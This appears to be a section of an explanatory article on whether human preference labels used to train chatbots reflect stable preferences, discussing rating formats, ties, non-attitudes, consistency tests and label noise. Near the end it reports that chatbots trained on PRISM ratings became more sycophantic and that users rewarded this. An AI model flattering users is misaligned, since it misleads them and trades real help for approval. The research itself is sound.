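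Thumbs ratings have only one boundary, so raters can't favor the extremes. Leniency still affects them, since a generous user may press thumbs-up for anything tolerable and a strict one only for something excellent. They also hide how far apart two ratings are. If everyone sets the boundary between two and three stars, film A from the earlier example gets two thumbs-up and B gets one, but if everyone sets it between three and four, A gets none and B still gets one.

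### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

A respondent's leniency cancels out in pairwise comparisons, and people also tend to agree with each other more than when they give ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 when based on comparisons and 0.70 when based on ratings. Comparisons still did better when the researchers used the same number of judgements for each method.

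Comparing two items differs from rating them in more than precision. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for a small chatbot's replies and separate comparisons of the same replies, with ties allowed. They checked whether the reply with the higher score also won the comparison.

| | Human annotators, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
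| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two formats disagree in about 60% of pairs, but most of these mismatches involve a tie. Someone who gives two replies a 6 may still slightly prefer one of them, so these results needn't conflict. Opposite winners are more troubling. When both formats produced a winner among the human annotators, the winners differed in 34% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the formats were unrelated.

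Changing the format probably didn't cause all of these reversals. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated a comparison in a second session preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% if they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% if "slightly better".

The format can also change which qualities people notice. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators who compared two replies chose the dense one because the other seemed dull. Those who scored the replies separately marked the dense one down, partly for not following the instructions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread inconsistency between AI judges' scores and comparisons too, in every model tested and particularly on harder questions.

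Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. They measured in percentage points how much this raised the chatbot's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by people.

| How people judged the replies | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
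| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons looked twice as good as training on ratings when people judged the results by comparing replies, but no better when they rated the replies. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons could therefore overestimate the improvement that users would report if they saw one reply at a time. This result doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the training sets contained about 46,500 comparisons and 24,600 ratings.

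### Choosing between two bad replies

Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and a model gives two replies that both recommend a dangerous dose. An annotator picks the one that suggests calling a pharmacist. The dataset records that reply as preferred, just as it would if both had been safe and one had been slightly clearer. A reward model trained on this comparison learns which reply is better, but not that both are too dangerous to show the user.

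Ties cause a similar loss. People had called 31% of the pairs equal, but Bansal and colleagues dropped these before training because the usual formula requires a winner. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is, but it also removes the pairs it predicts to be ties. Extended versions of the Bradley-Terry model can include ties, but they treat two excellent replies the same as two terrible ones.

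Ratings can supply the level that comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues ordered paintings by comparison and fixed the 1-to-5 scale with those whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these fixed points, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them.

A developer could ask annotators to choose the better of two chatbot replies and then say whether it is good enough to send. Strict and lenient annotators would answer the second question differently, so they would need to judge some of the same replies. But when they agreed that even the better reply was unacceptable, the developer could write a new one instead of training the chatbot to imitate the less dangerous of the two.

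## Whether a stable preference lies behind the answer

An annotator may call a reply good enough to send and a week later call it unacceptable. It is hard to say which answer was distorted, because a distorted answer departs from what the person really prefers, and she may not have had a settled preference on either day. The equation introduced earlier for an answer assumes that such a preference exists.

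Behavioural scientists have questioned that assumption since the 1960s. Applied to training data, their argument runs as follows:

1. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion.
2. Even when they care about the subject, they often form a judgement only when someone asks, from whatever comes to mind.
3. Some judgements of chatbot replies resemble the questions on which researchers have seen this happen.
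4. Some training labels therefore don't report a preference that existed before the question.

The classic evidence that people answer survey questions without having an opinion comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he reported that when people answered the same political questions twice, their two sets of answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to answer at random, giving what are known as non-attitudes. They may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The pattern of answers changes a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

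The psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which people form when asked. Someone can care about an operation's risks without having already decided how much risk is acceptable, so she may react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". Her answer reveals something about her, which a non-attitude does not, but it might have been different if the question had been worded differently.

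Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this argument to RLHF, accept that it doesn't cover every task. An annotator probably has a stable preference between a clear answer and a muddled one, but is less likely to have one about political neutrality, harm or emotional support.

The argument also does not apply to some distortions. Annotators who reward a chatbot for telling a user that antibiotics will cure her cold are making a mistake, even if they would have chosen differently the next day. The challenge is most serious where people's preferences are themselves the standard, as with tone or taste in films.

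### Choosing one option and rating the other higher

In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people's choices between gambles often conflict with the prices they put on them. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so both pay $9 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. These preference reversals are hard to explain if people look up a stored ranking, which should give the same order whether they are choosing or pricing.

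Bansal and colleagues found a seemingly similar conflict between ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies, but they collected the two kinds of judgement independently, so the results don't show that anyone reversed their own judgement. The conflicting pairs were also closer in quality than the others, so ordinary noise is a plausible cause.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants each talked to four chatbots side by side, then ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. The highest-rated chatbot also came first in the ranking in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the remaining trials, nearly a third, a person's favourite depended on whether they ranked or rated the chatbots. Yet both methods put the four chatbots in the same order on average, so most of these conflicts must have cancelled out.

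### Four kinds of answer and four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories, each with its own remedy.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled for the occasion | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
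| Measurement artefact | A misread task or misused scale | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Train on it |

Four tests have been proposed to distinguish stable preferences from non-attitudes and constructed preferences. Repeating an item after at least 20 others can expose non-attitudes. Rewording it can expose constructed preferences, since a request to "hack a computer" and a request to gain unauthorised access to one should seem equally harmful. Swapping the order of two replies catches annotators who choose by position. Comparing answers to related items shows whether someone has a coherent view of a topic such as privacy. At 50 cents per judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds only $250 to a $5,000 bill.

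However, repetition can't easily distinguish a weak preference from none. If a person chooses reply A with probability $p$ each time, independently, her two answers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Someone who chooses A three times out of four will give the same answer when asked again 62.5% of the time, while someone who tosses a coin will do so 50% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per annotator. With 20, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, which is too large to reliably tell these two people apart. The 68% agreement in the repeated comparisons described earlier is what we would see if everyone chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for this kind of wavering between close replies.

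### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tried their tests on two public datasets. In one, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people rated chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted into a hidden score from 1 to 100. In 683 pairs of ratings, the same person judged near-identical content, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs. But in more than half of the 136, the replies weren't identical, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently.

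The researchers therefore narrowed the set to 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were identical. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
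| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

These 44 pairs show that large inconsistencies happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical replies got similar scores.

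The classification also depends heavily on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgement of the content, including whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 18 pairs involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes. They cite this as support for their categories, but it follows largely from their definitions.

The inconsistent ratings of the greeting have another possible explanation. PRISM showed people up to four replies to an opening prompt at once, so the same greeting could have looked excellent beside a broken reply and dull beside a livelier one. If so, the annotator may have ranked the replies on each screen sensibly, and the inconsistency would not affect a reward model trained on those rankings.

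### Two wordings of the same request

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar requests. They found seven and judged three equivalent. For those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

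| Equivalent pair | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Looking for security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

One person gave 100 to the first reactor request and 0 to the second. Individual ratings of the app requests varied about as much, but their averages hardly differ, so those inconsistencies cancel out. The reactor averages differ by 15 points, which suggests that the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction. More annotators wouldn't remove that gap. The gap may not be an error, however, because a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may have seen a real difference in danger.

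In the other four pairs, that researcher judged one request to be more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of cases, people rated that request more than 15 points lower than the milder one. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

### Do inconsistent people see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. To measure consistency, they calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They counted people above the median ratio as inconsistent. If the gap came from instability, random answers would be making the data more permissive.

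But a person can get a high ratio without ever contradicting herself. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests on the same subjects that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. Here are two annotators who would give exactly the same ratings if asked again:

| | Children, harmless request | Children, harmful request | Finance, harmless request | Finance, harmful request | Average |
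|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each request | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Judges by topic | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 65 |

The annotator who judges by topic gives every request within a theme the same rating, so she appears perfectly consistent, and her average is 15 points higher. The other annotator would count as inconsistent because she judges each request on its merits. This may not be what happened in PluriHarms, but the ratio can't rule it out.

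The paper's main reported result is that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives a lower figure. With simulated panels of five, 17 of 150 verdicts (11%) changed when only the more consistent half of annotators took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the 18.6% comes from.

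Verdicts also flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues designed nearly two thirds of the requests to fall near the middle of the harm scale. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say whether filtering would improve one is an open question.

### Better noise models and more careful annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that statisticians can already model unreliable answers, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty. They reply that a single noise model would blur the difference between having no opinion and having one that depends on the wording. Their reply is more convincing for constructed preferences than for non-attitudes, because a model can learn to ignore an annotator whose answers predict nothing, but it can't detect that a wording has shifted everyone's answers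 if all its data used that wording.

Another objection is that people just aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and content. But inattention could still explain that variation, because bored people would probably be least careful with greetings, where the supposed non-attitudes are concentrated. The cause matters because better pay or shorter sessions may make people more attentive, but won't give them opinions they don't have. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted a person's inconsistency ratio, so companies can't use them to screen out unreliable annotators.

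People's answers can be fairly stable when the question is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two replies were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again much later in reverse order, no answer moved by more than one point. This is a lenient standard, since one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people each made 20 comparisons of chatbot replies. For four of these, Wu then presented the rejected reply as the participant's choice and asked them to explain it. Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the substituted reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

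Psychologists call this choice blindness. It is good evidence that an annotator's written explanation doesn't prove she had a reason when she chose, but weaker evidence that she had no preference. The page showed only one reply, so she may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts she had picked, or noticed the swap and not bothered to complain. Some explanations fit the original choice better than the reply on the screen. The 91% also doesn't measure errors in ordinary training data, since annotation sites don't normally swap people's choices.

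### When missing preferences average out

The most common defence of current practice is that inconsistent answers cancel out in large datasets. This is mostly right if those answers are random. Suppose 20% of annotators have no opinion and toss a coin, while 70% of the rest prefer reply A. Reply A then gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the votes, so it still wins, but by a smaller margin.

People without an opinion may instead rely on an easy cue, such as length. Suppose they make up 20% of raters and choose the longer of two equally good replies 80% of the time, while the other raters split evenly. The longer reply will then win 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%, of comparisons. The reward model learns a preference for length, although no rater in this example has a considered one. More data won't remove this bias, because it is tied to a feature of the replies and doesn't average out.

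Even random errors can have this effect if they are common enough. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset after reversing randomly chosen labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected replies halved when about 16% were reversed, which is the error rate we would expect if a third of all labels were chosen at random. A larger model withstood about twice as many errors. The small model also relied more on length as errors increased, and the correlation between length and its scores rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were wrong. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss these changes.

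Errors in close comparisons did more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest difference according to the original model, the learned signal almost disappeared. This test overstates the danger from indecision, because people who can't decide would get only about half of those labels wrong.

### Consistent answers can still be biased

When someone repeats a rating, only the random noise in their answer should change. A fondness for lists will affect both ratings equally. The table compares two annotators, assuming that the true value of the replies has variance 1 and is unrelated to list formatting.

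| | Variance from noise | Variance from list bias | Correlation between her two ratings | Correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased but changeable | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Steady but fond of lists | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

A developer who kept only the more consistent annotator would keep the worse judge. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", while another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both would pass a repetition test, even though they are answering different questions. Interviews would be a better way to discover this.

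*PRISM-X* shows that preferences can last for years and still reward the wrong things when used for training. Kirk and colleagues invited people back two years after they had contributed ratings to PRISM. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weak evidence of stability, because people readily agree with statements and readily accepted swapped choices in Wu's experiment.

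People's new choices are better evidence. Participants compared four chatbots without knowing which was which: the original model, two versions trained on the old PRISM ratings, and one given only a description of the user. The two trained versions together won 60% of first-reply choices, against 50% expected by chance, so the old ratings had captured something lasting. The version that also learned each participant's individual tastes scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, so most of what the ratings captured was common to many people.

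The trained versions also wrote first replies that were about 16% longer and, according to an AI grader, more sycophantic. People rated more sycophantic conversations higher even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. So the preference for sycophancy appears to be stable, and it would pass a consistency test.

### Checking answers against later events

Stronger validation compares a rating with something other than another rating, such as later behaviour. Jin and colleagues, whose participants wrote private notes while chatting, found that adding these notes improved predictions of what users did next by a relative 41.7%. The notes evidently contained information that the messages did not. But they included people's reasons for sending messages as well as their reactions to replies, so the gain doesn't validate satisfaction ratings by themselves.

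In *PRISM-X*, the chatbot that someone wrote to first, or wrote to most, was also their stated favourite in only about 30–39% of trials, not far above the 25% expected by chance. The ratings may still be right, because people may write more to a chatbot they need to correct. Behaviour is a useful check on ratings only when it is clearly connected to value, such as whether someone followed the advice and was glad they did.

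*RLHS*, the hindsight study described earlier, combined a delayed judgement with a measured outcome. Participants used a chatbot to decide whether to buy something, rated their satisfaction, and rated their satisfaction again after learning how the decision had turned out. When the chatbot had been trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction fell sharply after participants learned the outcome, and their initial ratings had no significant correlation with how much the decision had benefited them. When the chatbot had been trained on hindsight feedback, the correlation was significant and satisfaction did not clearly fall.

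The contrast suggests that how well a rating measures value depends partly on the chatbot. The immediate ratings without a significant correlation may still have been informative.

A developer could run a similar check on real conversations by asking 400 randomly chosen users for a rating right away and again a week later. The developer would also record independently whether each user's problem was solved. If all 400 gave complete answers, the correlation between rating and outcome would have a standard error of about 0.05. If the two ratings agreed with each other but not with the outcome, users would have a stable opinion that was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had helped. As with the random surveys, the developer would need to repeat the check after each round of training on the ratings.
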